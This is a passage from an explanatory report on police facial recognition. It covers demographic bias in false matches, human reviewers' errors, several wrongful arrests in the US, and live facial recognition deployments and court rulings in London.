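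Photography explains little of the difference in false matches between groups. Geradts used a statistical model to correct the similarity scores between strangers for image quality, sex, age, glasses and facial hair, and the effect of ancestry shrank by only about a sixth. NIST attributes most false matches to similar anatomy, but this is hard to separate from the effect of training data, because the similarity a network calculates between two faces depends on which details it has learned to use.

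### What can reduce them

Retraining addresses the cause of the problem, but only the developer can do it. Linghu and colleagues changed the training to push apart the templates of the ten most similar strangers from the same group. This made the networks fairer than balanced data alone did and kept their accuracy competitive. Other researchers have tried to remove information about race or sex from the templates, but this often makes recognition worse because that information also helps tell people apart.

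Any operator can raise the threshold immediately, but this causes more misses. Setting a separate threshold for each group would add fewer. In the invented example above, a threshold of 0.45 for group B gives it the same FMR as group A has at 0.40. But the operator would have to know or guess the race of everyone it checks, and members of group B would need a higher score to get through the same gate. In a search for an unknown person, the operator may have only the picture to go by. For similar reasons, Geradts rejects separate conversions for court evidence, and found that they did not improve accuracy overall.

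Another method adjusts each score without asking which group anyone belongs to. The system also compares the probe with a fixed set of other people's faces and calculates

adjusted score = (score − average score against the set) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

A face that resembles many strangers has a high average score, so the method lowers its scores. Geradts used 600 faces and kept only the 100 highest scores for the calculation. On real photographs degraded to CCTV quality, this reduced the gap in false match rate between the highest and lowest groups from more than threefold to about twofold. But when he applied the method to real surveillance pictures, 4% to 7% of the pairs showing different people received a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly favours a match. A simpler version that used all 600 scores made this error for only 0.5% of such pairs, so a laboratory would have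 to test each version before relying on it in court.

### Have the best algorithms removed the problem?

Some recent results suggest that accuracy varies little between demographic groups. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary of an earlier National Physical Laboratory test of NEC's software, reports no demographic variation in retrospective searches. The Home Office makes a similar claim about the Idemia software that replaced it, and NIST's mixed-population test included an algorithm with fairly even error rates across groups.

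But a finding of "no significant variation" depends as much on the software's setting as on the software itself. Cognitec's software also had no significant differences in false positives at a setting of 0.85. The police had already given up a stricter setting because it produced too few leads, and they could do the same with new software.

Statistical significance also depends on how many people took part. The Cognitec test included 60 Black women and about 590 searches for them when their photographs were not in the gallery. If a system returned no false positives in 590 independent searches, its true rate could still be as high as 0.5%. A test of that size can detect a gap like the one at 0.80 but could easily miss a smaller one that would matter over 25,000 searches a month.

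A highly accurate algorithm can still be wrong more often for some groups. Grother addresses whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased with a chart for one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. At an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, its rate in the worst group was about 1 in 150. Some algorithms now differ little between groups, but buyers have to check the particular version at the threshold they will use.

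One group can receive more false matches than others even if error rates are identical for every group. As in the casino example, the expected number of false matches is the number of searches multiplied by the FMR and the size of the gallery, and one group may be over-represented in both the searches and the gallery.

Suppose a town has 100,000 residents in group A and 900,000 in group B. Group A makes up 10% of the town but 40% of the police gallery and 40% of the people searched for. The false match rate (FMR) is one in a million within each group, and the software never matches a person in one group to someone in the other.

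| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for people not in the gallery | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Photographs in the gallery | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Expected false matches | 160 | 360 |
| False matches per 1,000 residents | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A resident in group A is four times as likely to be falsely matched as one in the other group, although the software treats both groups alike. Fairer software cannot correct this, because the difference comes from whom the police arrest, photograph and search for.

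The National Physical Laboratory found that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. It recalculated its results as if the searches had followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, white men then made up 29% of the false top-ranked candidates, compared with 4% when it searched for every group equally often. The algorithm's bias was still visible, since white men account for about 69% of the arrests but only 29% of the false candidates, while Asian men account for 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false candidates. The laboratory kept equal numbers of each group in its gallery, so the shares in the real database would be different.

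Officers' choices can add to the imbalance. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) gives figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from the force. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whose faces officers chose to scan with a phone, but 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. The figures cover only 271 people, and the force says it is reviewing its approach. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO tells forces to test routinely for bias from both the software and the make-up of their watchlists. Forces can also change who is in the gallery by deleting photographs they have no right to hold. The inspectors found in November that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted.

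## What happens when police search for a suspect's face?

Police use retrospective facial recognition after a crime, usually to identify someone in a CCTV still. Forces generally tell officers to treat a result as a lead and to find other evidence before arresting anyone. How well this protects innocent people depends on the staff who review the list of possible matches and the detectives who act on it.

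### From a CCTV still to an arrest

A search usually passes through six stages, sometimes in more than one agency.

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The detective picks the clearest picture of the offender | The picture is blurred or shows somebody else |
| Search | Software compares it with a gallery, such as custody or driving licence photographs | The offender is not in the gallery |
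| Candidate list | The software returns the most similar faces | With no threshold, it returns a full list of innocent people |
| Comparison | A trained reviewer rejects the faces that differ | The reviewer accepts a lookalike |
| Corroboration | The detective looks for evidence that has nothing to do with the face, such as phone records | The detective skips this, or only asks a witness whether the faces look alike |
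| Warrant | A judge decides whether the evidence justifies an arrest | The detective leaves out the weaknesses of the match |

In the United States, a judge can issue an arrest warrant only with probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to believe the person committed the crime. The judge normally sees only what the detective has written.

The share of names given to detectives that are wrong depends heavily on how often the gallery contains the offender. Suppose reviewers pick out the offender from 70% of the lists that contain him, and pick an innocent person from 30% of the lists that do not. If the gallery contains the offender in 400 of 1,000 searches, detectives receive 280 correct names and 180 wrong ones, so 39% are wrong. If it contains him in 800, they receive 560 correct names and 60 wrong ones, so about 10% are wrong. A detective who receives a name usually cannot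 tell whether the offender was in the gallery.

### Why the closest lookalikes are the hardest to reject

Few people have a double among their neighbours, but a gallery of several million faces may well contain someone who looks very like them, and the software finds that person. If the offender is not in the gallery, the reviewer has to reject every face the software returns, though these are the most similar out of millions.

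White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people check the candidates that such software returns. They searched more than a million Australian passport photographs with Cognitec software, an older version of the kind in which British police later found bias. Each participant saw a photograph of a passport applicant with a list of eight candidates. In half the lists, the researchers had replaced the lowest-ranked candidate with a photograph from the applicant's previous passport. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not among the eight.

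In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of the adults and 39% of the children. The second experiment included passport staff and allowed 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport staff who review candidate lists | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport reviewers, who check about 60 such lists on a working day. The passport staff's individual scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to years in the job. The specialists missed the applicant as often as everybody else did, but they were much less likely to pick the wrong person, which in a police search would put an innocent person under suspicion.

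In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people made errors on only 30% of lists of ten photographs chosen by humans. White and colleagues attribute part of the difference to ageing, since the two photographs of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain the errors on lists without the applicant. They conclude that software searching a huge database had found closer lookalikes than people had found in a small one.

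Police may do better or worse than the participants in the experiment. A detective can spend longer than 18 seconds on a list, but CCTV stills are usually much worse than passport photographs. Current software also finds the right person more often, though the wrong candidates it returns may be even harder to reject.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared people and software on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The people included forensic examiners, who prepare reports for court, and reviewers, who make quicker decisions, for example on visa applications (UNSW, *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, 2018). They also included super-recognisers, who have a natural talent for faces. Everyone rated how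 likely it was that both photographs in a pair showed the same person.

The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that two images of the same person get a higher rating than images of two different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

| Group or algorithm | Number | Accuracy (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
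| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Algorithms from 2017 | 2 | 0.85 and 0.96 |

The best algorithm outscored the typical examiner, and algorithms have improved greatly since. Averaging the ratings of several examiners also raised accuracy, and combining one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners. That gain came from combining separate judgments. A police reviewer, however, sees only faces that the software has already selected, so if the features that produce a high score also convince the reviewer, the reviewer will tend to repeat the software's mistakes.

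Choosing staff for their talent helps, but does not solve the problem. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers answered 76% of the Australian candidate list test correctly. Examiners scored 69%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How the software's settings affect the reviewer

Operators can raise the threshold to reduce false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the people who check the remaining ones. They ran four commercial algorithms on good portraits of about 2,000 people and sorted the pairs of photos of different people by score. They showed the highest-scoring pairs from three ranges of false match rate (FMR) to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of photos of different people and three of the same person, all chosen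 with the same algorithm.

| Strictest range of settings at which the software would declare a match | Pairs of strangers that volunteers accepted |
|---|---|
| FMR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| FMR between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| FMR between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |

The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs. The choice of algorithm mattered too, although all four were about equally accurate. In the strictest range, volunteers accepted roughly 17% of one algorithm's false matches and 29% of another's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should ask how many mistakes an algorithm makes and how well people can catch them.

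A stricter threshold still reduces the number of false matches that reviewers accept. In a million comparisons between strangers, an FMR of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches. Judging by the volunteers' error rates, reviewers would accept about 90 of them. An FMR of 1 in 100,000 produces ten false matches, and reviewers would accept about two. But an operator who assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors at every setting will overestimate the protection they give, especially at the strictest settings.

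The volunteers compared single pairs, so the experiment does not directly measure how well people review a candidate list. Unlike police reviewers, they also did not know that software had declared a match. Knowing this may lead reviewers to trust the software too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Stewart and Kukucka tested 149 people recruited online for this bias in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). Participants compared a picture of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was believed to be him. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate with the 98 as more similar to the robber (4.2) than the one with the 84 (3.2). The scores did not affect which candidate participants chose, but 110 of the 149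 chose somebody.

In a second task, the researchers described three candidates, at random, as having committed similar crimes, having been in prison at the time or having served in the US Coast Guard. Participants most often picked the one said to have committed similar crimes. Trained examiners might resist such cues better, but a police force can still easily shuffle the list and hide scores and criminal records from the reviewer until the comparison is over.

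### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's cameras recorded him, but the image was grainy and badly lit, and he was looking away. Detroit police asked Michigan State Police to run the image through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills.

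A Detroit detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams, and the detective obtained a warrant. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When officers showed him a still from the video, he held it next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

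Williams sued in April 2021, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* sets out his claim that the detective misled the judge by leaving important facts out of the warrant application. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes James Craig, the police chief at the time, who testified that the detective's work was "clearly sloppy, sloppy". The case settled before a trial could decide Williams's claim. Detroit paid him $300,000, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

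The line-up added almost no evidence, though it appeared to confirm the search. A line-up can be good evidence if detectives suspect someone for another reason, such as a fingerprint, because an innocent suspect would then have no particular reason to look like the offender. Facial recognition software selects a suspect because of that resemblance, and the other photographs in the line-up usually show people who fit only a general description, so even a careful witness is likely to choose the lookalike. The contractor's choice had an even weaker basis, since she was comparing Williams with the same video that the software had used.

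ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes all three known wrongful arrests from face searches in Detroit to line-ups of this kind. The people arrested were all Black.

### Detroit's new rules

The settlement of June 2024 is therefore largely about line-ups. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main rules:

- Officers may not arrest someone on a search result alone, or on a search result and a line-up that directly follows it.
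- They may not hold a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence also links the suspect to the crime.
- The department must train officers in the risks of the technology, including its higher error rates for people of colour.

The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also requires examiners and investigators to complete forms for every search. It gave the department 180 days to audit its past cases. *Williams v. City of Detroit* (Acker and O'Hara, 2023) specifies that the audit covers every case since February 2017 in which police used a search to obtain an arrest warrant. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028.

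These rules would have stopped the Williams case at the line-up, because the detective had no other evidence against Williams. They do not make reviewers better at rejecting lookalikes, and they bind only one police department.

### Three other arrests

In 2019, a man suspected of shoplifting at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, gave police a fake driving licence before escaping. A facial recognition search using the licence photograph led police to Nijeer Parks, who spent about ten days in jail. Parks had been about 30 miles away at the time of the suspected theft, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

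Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking in February 2023. They had run a facial recognition search using CCTV pictures, and the victim had picked her from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. In her lawsuit, Woodruff argued that police should have checked further because nobody had described the woman involved in the robbery as pregnant. According to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, the department changed its policies on searches and line-ups after her arrest, before it settled with Williams.

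Police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from where he lives. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks later. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), Dillon says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. His lawsuit alleges that police searched with poor-quality pictures and that the software reported "a 93% match". If it did, the figure was probably a similarity score, not a 93% chance that the pictures showed the same person.

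The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the search system and is one of the defendants, replied that results are "never 'matches'". It denies failing to train officers, but agrees that it was wrong to find probable cause solely because Dillon's photograph appeared in the results. It blames the Jacksonville Beach officer, whose department declined to comment. Dillon and the sheriff's office therefore disagree mostly about who was responsible for preventing the arrest.

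### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody because of a facial recognition search in North Dakota. A woman had used a fake ID to withdraw money from banks around Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who use software from Clearview AI, searched with photographs from fake IDs and sent Lipps's name to the Fargo police.

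Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the CCTV pictures of the woman at the bank, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, pointed out in March 2026 that the person who uses a fake ID may not be the person in its photograph. Better software would not have corrected the detectives' mistake. Even if the picture on the card was of Lipps, it would have shown only that a thief had used her photograph.

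Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) cites a local television report that a Fargo detective then compared the CCTV video with Lipps's social media and licence photographs. West Fargo police, investigating a similar fraud in their city, decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Fargo police sent their case to prosecutors, who obtained a warrant, and officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps in July 2025.

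She stayed in a Tennessee jail until October. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) attributes the delay to an unrelated probation matter, whereas FindLaw says she was contesting extradition. In North Dakota, she could not pay the $100,000 bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that she says placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

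Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck in September 2026 for $10 million. She alleges that her build, face and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video, that Heck did not investigate properly, and that she lost her home and car while in jail. No court has yet tested these claims, and the city denies all of them and has asked a judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

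Zibolski, who has since retired, admitted mistakes and banned his officers from using other departments' face recognition. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) quotes him as saying that a supervisor could now suggest further steps before a case goes to prosecutors. But his successor has stressed that prosecutors and a judge found probable cause, according to Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*. That finding may help the city's defence, though it is weak evidence that the investigation was sound, because the prosecutors and judge relied on what Fargo's detectives had told them.

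### The Kentucky ruling

A federal judge addressed that problem in November 2026. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on face recognition to identify him.

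Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the judge, S. Chad Meredith, to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith refused. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

A warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it, but it may not if the officer misled the judge who issued it. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got his warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Meredith also refused at this stage to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established.

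When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes that the claimant's version of the facts is true. Osorio still has to prove his version, and Kilmer can raise immunity again once there is evidence. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, but it gives detectives a personal reason to tell judges how they found a suspect. A department's own policy may not be enough, since Osorio says that Florence already had a policy of treating search results only as leads.

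### How many wrongful arrests have there been?

CBS News reported in June 2026, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, that "over a dozen" wrongful arrests linked to the technology were known. Further lawsuits are in progress. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, describes one against police in Reno, Nevada, which also concerns their reliance on a private security system. ACLU of Minnesota has sued the city of Bloomington and Hennepin County on behalf of a man named Perryman.

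The true total is unknown and almost certainly higher. Police reports do not always mention a search, and in many places nobody has to tell the defendant about it. If prosecutors drop the charges after a few days, the person arrested may never learn why police suspected them. An innocent person who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence will not be counted. Most of the known cases involve people who had a strong alibi and found a lawyer willing to investigate.

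The rate of wrongful arrests is even harder to establish, because it also requires the number of arrests that followed a search, which the United States does not count nationally. A dozen wrongful arrests would be a very low rate among 100,000 arrests and a high one among 500. Audits like the one Detroit agreed to could provide a rate for individual departments.

There is better evidence that officers skip the corroboration stage. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that officers often arrested the software's most likely match without first investigating for themselves. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police use of the technology, but the *Post*'s findings came from police records.

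### Do searches solve crimes?

Police forces usually describe the benefits by counting searches and possible matches. New York's police department received 9,850 requests for searches in 2019 and reported 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases. About a quarter of requests produced a possible match. The department did not report how many of the matches were correct, or how many of those cases detectives would have solved anyway. The UK figure of 25,000 police database searches a month also measures use rather than results.

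Craig, Detroit's former police chief, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it by itself. This was an informal estimate, and he was defending its use as one part of an investigation. A lead that is usually wrong can still be valuable in a murder case with no other suspects if detectives check it and drop it when the evidence does not fit. It is dangerous if they treat it as an identification.

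Face searches have clearly helped in some cases. After a gunman killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland in 2018, police had him in custody but were struggling to identify him from his fingerprints. A face search gave them his name. The conditions were unusually good, because officers could take a fresh photograph and already knew they had the right man. Police have neither advantage when they search with a blurred still of a stranger who has left the scene.

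In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues examined data from 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that serious violence fell more in cities whose police had adopted face recognition, without a rise in racial disparities in arrests for violence. In a 2022 study, some of the same researchers had associated the technology with a wider gap between the arrest rates of Black and white people.

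Neither study can fully separate the effect of face recognition from other differences between the cities that bought it and those that didn't. A department that adopts it early may also have more money, more cameras or more detectives. Much of the data also predates the deep networks that made the software accurate. A more direct test would compare how often police solve similar cases with and without a face search, and record how many of the people they arrest turn out to be innocent.

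## What happens when police scan faces in the street?

Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a list of people the police want to find, whereas a retrospective search starts with a crime and a picture of a suspect. UK forces scanned 8.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

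### How a deployment works

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) is one of the heaviest users. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) sets out the main rules of its policy. A typical deployment has seven steps:

1. Commanders choose a place and a reason. The policy allows only three kinds of deployment: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will appear. A senior officer has to authorise each one and consider whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting.
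2. Staff build the watchlist from photographs of people who meet the policy's criteria, such as suspects wanted for arrest and missing people.
3. Officers put up signs and switch on the cameras. The software makes a template of each face it detects and compares it with every face on the watchlist.
4. If a score reaches the threshold, the system sends officers an alert with the two pictures.
5. An officer compares the pictures and decides whether to approach the person.
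6. Officers stop the person, ask questions and check their identity. They may then make an arrest or let the person go.
7. The system deletes the template of anyone who does not trigger an alert, immediately and automatically. The Met's rules also require staff to delete the watchlist within 24 hours of the deployment, and data from alerts within 31 days.

The system also blurs the faces of unmatched people in the video that the operator watches. It keeps no template of someone who walks past without triggering an alert, but the police have still checked that person against a list of suspects.

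### One false alert in 300,000, or one in 100?

The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts. Officers arrested none of those ten people and did not stop four of them.

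The force usually divides the false alerts by the number of faces:

10 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 0.0003%

This is close to a false positive identification rate (FPIR), since hardly anyone who passes is on the watchlist. Critics often prefer to divide by the number of alerts. Because no false alert led to an arrest, the 962 arrests imply at least 962 correct alerts, so the share of alerts that were false was at most

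10 ÷ (962 + 10) ≈ 1%

The true share is lower, because many correct alerts do not end in an arrest. The table applies both calculations to other deployments. A dash means there were no false alerts.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | At least 962 | 10 | 0.0003% | 1% at most |
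| Met, calendar year 2025 | Over 3.5 million | At least 1,010 | 12 | 0.0003% | 1.2% at most |
| Sussex Police | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | – | – |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The Met's 2025 figures for faces scanned and arrests come from South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Its false alert figures come from Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The Sussex figures come from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The figures for British Transport Police, which tried the cameras at London stations, come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

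The station cameras had about the same false alert rate per face as the Met's, but their only alert was wrong. The rate per face measures how likely a commuter is to be picked out by mistake. To judge how far to trust an alert, an officer needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which depends on how many wanted people walk past, as in the earlier base-rate example. The Met's cameras found many, with at least one arrest for every 3,500 faces.

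The share of alerts that were wrong used to be a much stronger argument against the police. In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex examined 42 matches from the Met's early trials and could verify only eight as correct. Campaigners who want to show that the current system achieves little can now make a better case with the arrest rate. South East Londoner puts it at three arrests for every 10,000 people scanned.

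A false alert rate of one in 300,000 requires a very strict threshold. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, that rate implies about one false match in three billion comparisons. Neither figure shows how many wanted people walked past undetected at that threshold. No law sets the threshold that police must use, as Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* notes, and officers have previously used one at which the software was biased against Black people.

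Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 were for Black people. The Met called the sample very small and said that any imbalance was not statistically significant. The claim about significance is plausible only if the proportion of Black people among those scanned was far higher than in London as a whole, where it was about 13.5% at the 2021 census. If each false alert had been equally likely to fall on any Londoner, the chance of eight or more of the ten being for Black people would be about four in a million. If half of the people scanned were Black, the chance would be 5.5%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

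Even a significant result would not prove that the software was at fault, since Black people may be over-represented on the watchlists. But a Black passer-by's risk of a mistaken stop is the same whichever explanation is correct.

### Did the Croydon cameras reduce crime?

Most deployments use cameras on a police van. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met instead fixed cameras to lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of North End, a pedestrianised shopping street in Croydon, south London. Staff could watch the footage remotely but switched the cameras on only when officers were in the area, according to the IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*.

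The cameras scanned 470,000 faces over 24 operations and led to 173 arrests. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls by 21%.

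At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests would take about 101 hours, so the cameras were running for only about 2% of the six months. They could still have reduced crime at other times, because some of the people arrested might otherwise have offended again, and other people might have stayed away. More than 60% of those arrested had committed their offences in Croydon, which makes the first explanation more plausible. But a comparison with the previous winter cannot separate the effect of the cameras from other changes.

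Crime may have been falling across London. In January 2026, the Met was already crediting the technology for a record low in the city's murder rate, so it can hardly assume that no other trends affected the rest of London. The force also chose Croydon partly for its high crime, and places chosen after a bad period often improve anyway. Each operation put extra officers on the street, and they can deter crime without a camera. The Met had also used live facial recognition in Croydon before, so the previous year does not give a reliable picture of the town without it.

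A fair test needs a comparison area: another busy town centre with a similar level of crime, a similar trend over several years and no live facial recognition. It should be too far away for offenders to move there from Croydon. The estimate would then be

effect = change in Croydon − change in the comparison area

If crime in the other town fell by 8%, the cameras and the officers together could account for a fall of about 2.5 percentage points. To separate their effects, the Met would need a third town that received the same number of extra officers but no cameras. It would also have to count crimes in the streets around North End, in case offenders had only moved there.

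One town of each kind would still not be enough, because crime varies by chance. If an area recorded 100 violent offences against women and girls one winter and 79 the next, chance could easily explain the drop. A better experiment would randomly choose which of a dozen or more suitable town centres got the cameras first.

The Met has not waited for such a test. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that it kept using the Croydon cameras and planned to put similar ones in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

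### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, a Met camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Thompson, a Black man in his late thirties, volunteers with a group that supports young people in areas affected by youth violence. Officers stopped and questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

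The software is known to have trouble telling siblings apart, and so does an officer who has only a few seconds to compare two pictures. After the system misidentified him, Thompson had to prove that he was not someone else. Without facial recognition, the police would have had no reason to ask him for proof.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. Their case relied heavily on an earlier one from Wales. South Wales Police had scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, while he was in central Cardiff in December 2017, and probably again at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points:

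- The rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires.
- The force's data protection assessment was inadequate, because it wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe this right.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its legal duty to promote equality required.

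The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. They considered its effect on him negligible, and said that scanning thousands of other people did not give that effect more weight. This reasoning is a serious obstacle for campaigners, because a scan lasting a fraction of a second does little to any one person, and they object mainly to scanning everybody.

Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy of September 2024 had the same fault as the Welsh rules because it covered so much of London that officers could put the cameras almost anywhere busy. The High Court unanimously rejected their claim in April 2026. It found that the policy clearly limited why police could deploy the cameras, where they could put them and who could be on a watchlist. Police had to identify hotspots from crime data, intelligence and the force's experience, not from an officer's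 hunch or the size of the crowd. The judges also disagreed that live facial recognition had become much more intrusive since the Bridges case.

The ruling is narrower than a general finding that live facial recognition is lawful. The claimants accepted that police have the power to use it and did not challenge its use at major events. They also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had neglected its equality duty. The judges refused to admit expert evidence on how effective the technology is and how much of London the policy covers, because neither would settle the legal question. The Met adopted the policy about seven months after it stopped Thompson, so the judges did not examine the rules in force that day.

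It is unclear whether the Court of Appeal will hear the case. For now, the main limits on the Met are in a document that the Met wrote and can change, though the government has said it will introduce a statute.

### New Orleans and a private camera network

A written limit on police use of facial recognition does little if officers can get the same service from someone else. In 2022, the New Orleans city council allowed police to use facial recognition only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, with trained examiners checking the results. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a local non-profit run by a former police officer.

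Project NOLA operates thousands of cameras on homes, businesses and other private property, more than 200 of which could recognise faces. It compiled its own watchlist, and when someone on the list passed a camera, its system sent the location to officers' phones in an alert. The *Post* linked the alerts to dozens of arrests, some for non-violent offences, and found that the police had left these arrests out of their required reports to the council.

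Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 while she checked whether they complied with the ordinance. The next month, ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA's cameras spotted two of them in the French Quarter. The case shows that such a network can find dangerous people quickly, but the known figures count arrests and don't measure how often the alerts were wrong.

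The arrangement also lacked most of the steps in a London deployment. No senior officer had to justify each place and time, and a private organisation decided whom to look for. The police did not operate the cameras, but their officers acted on the alerts.

### From wanted suspects to immigration checks

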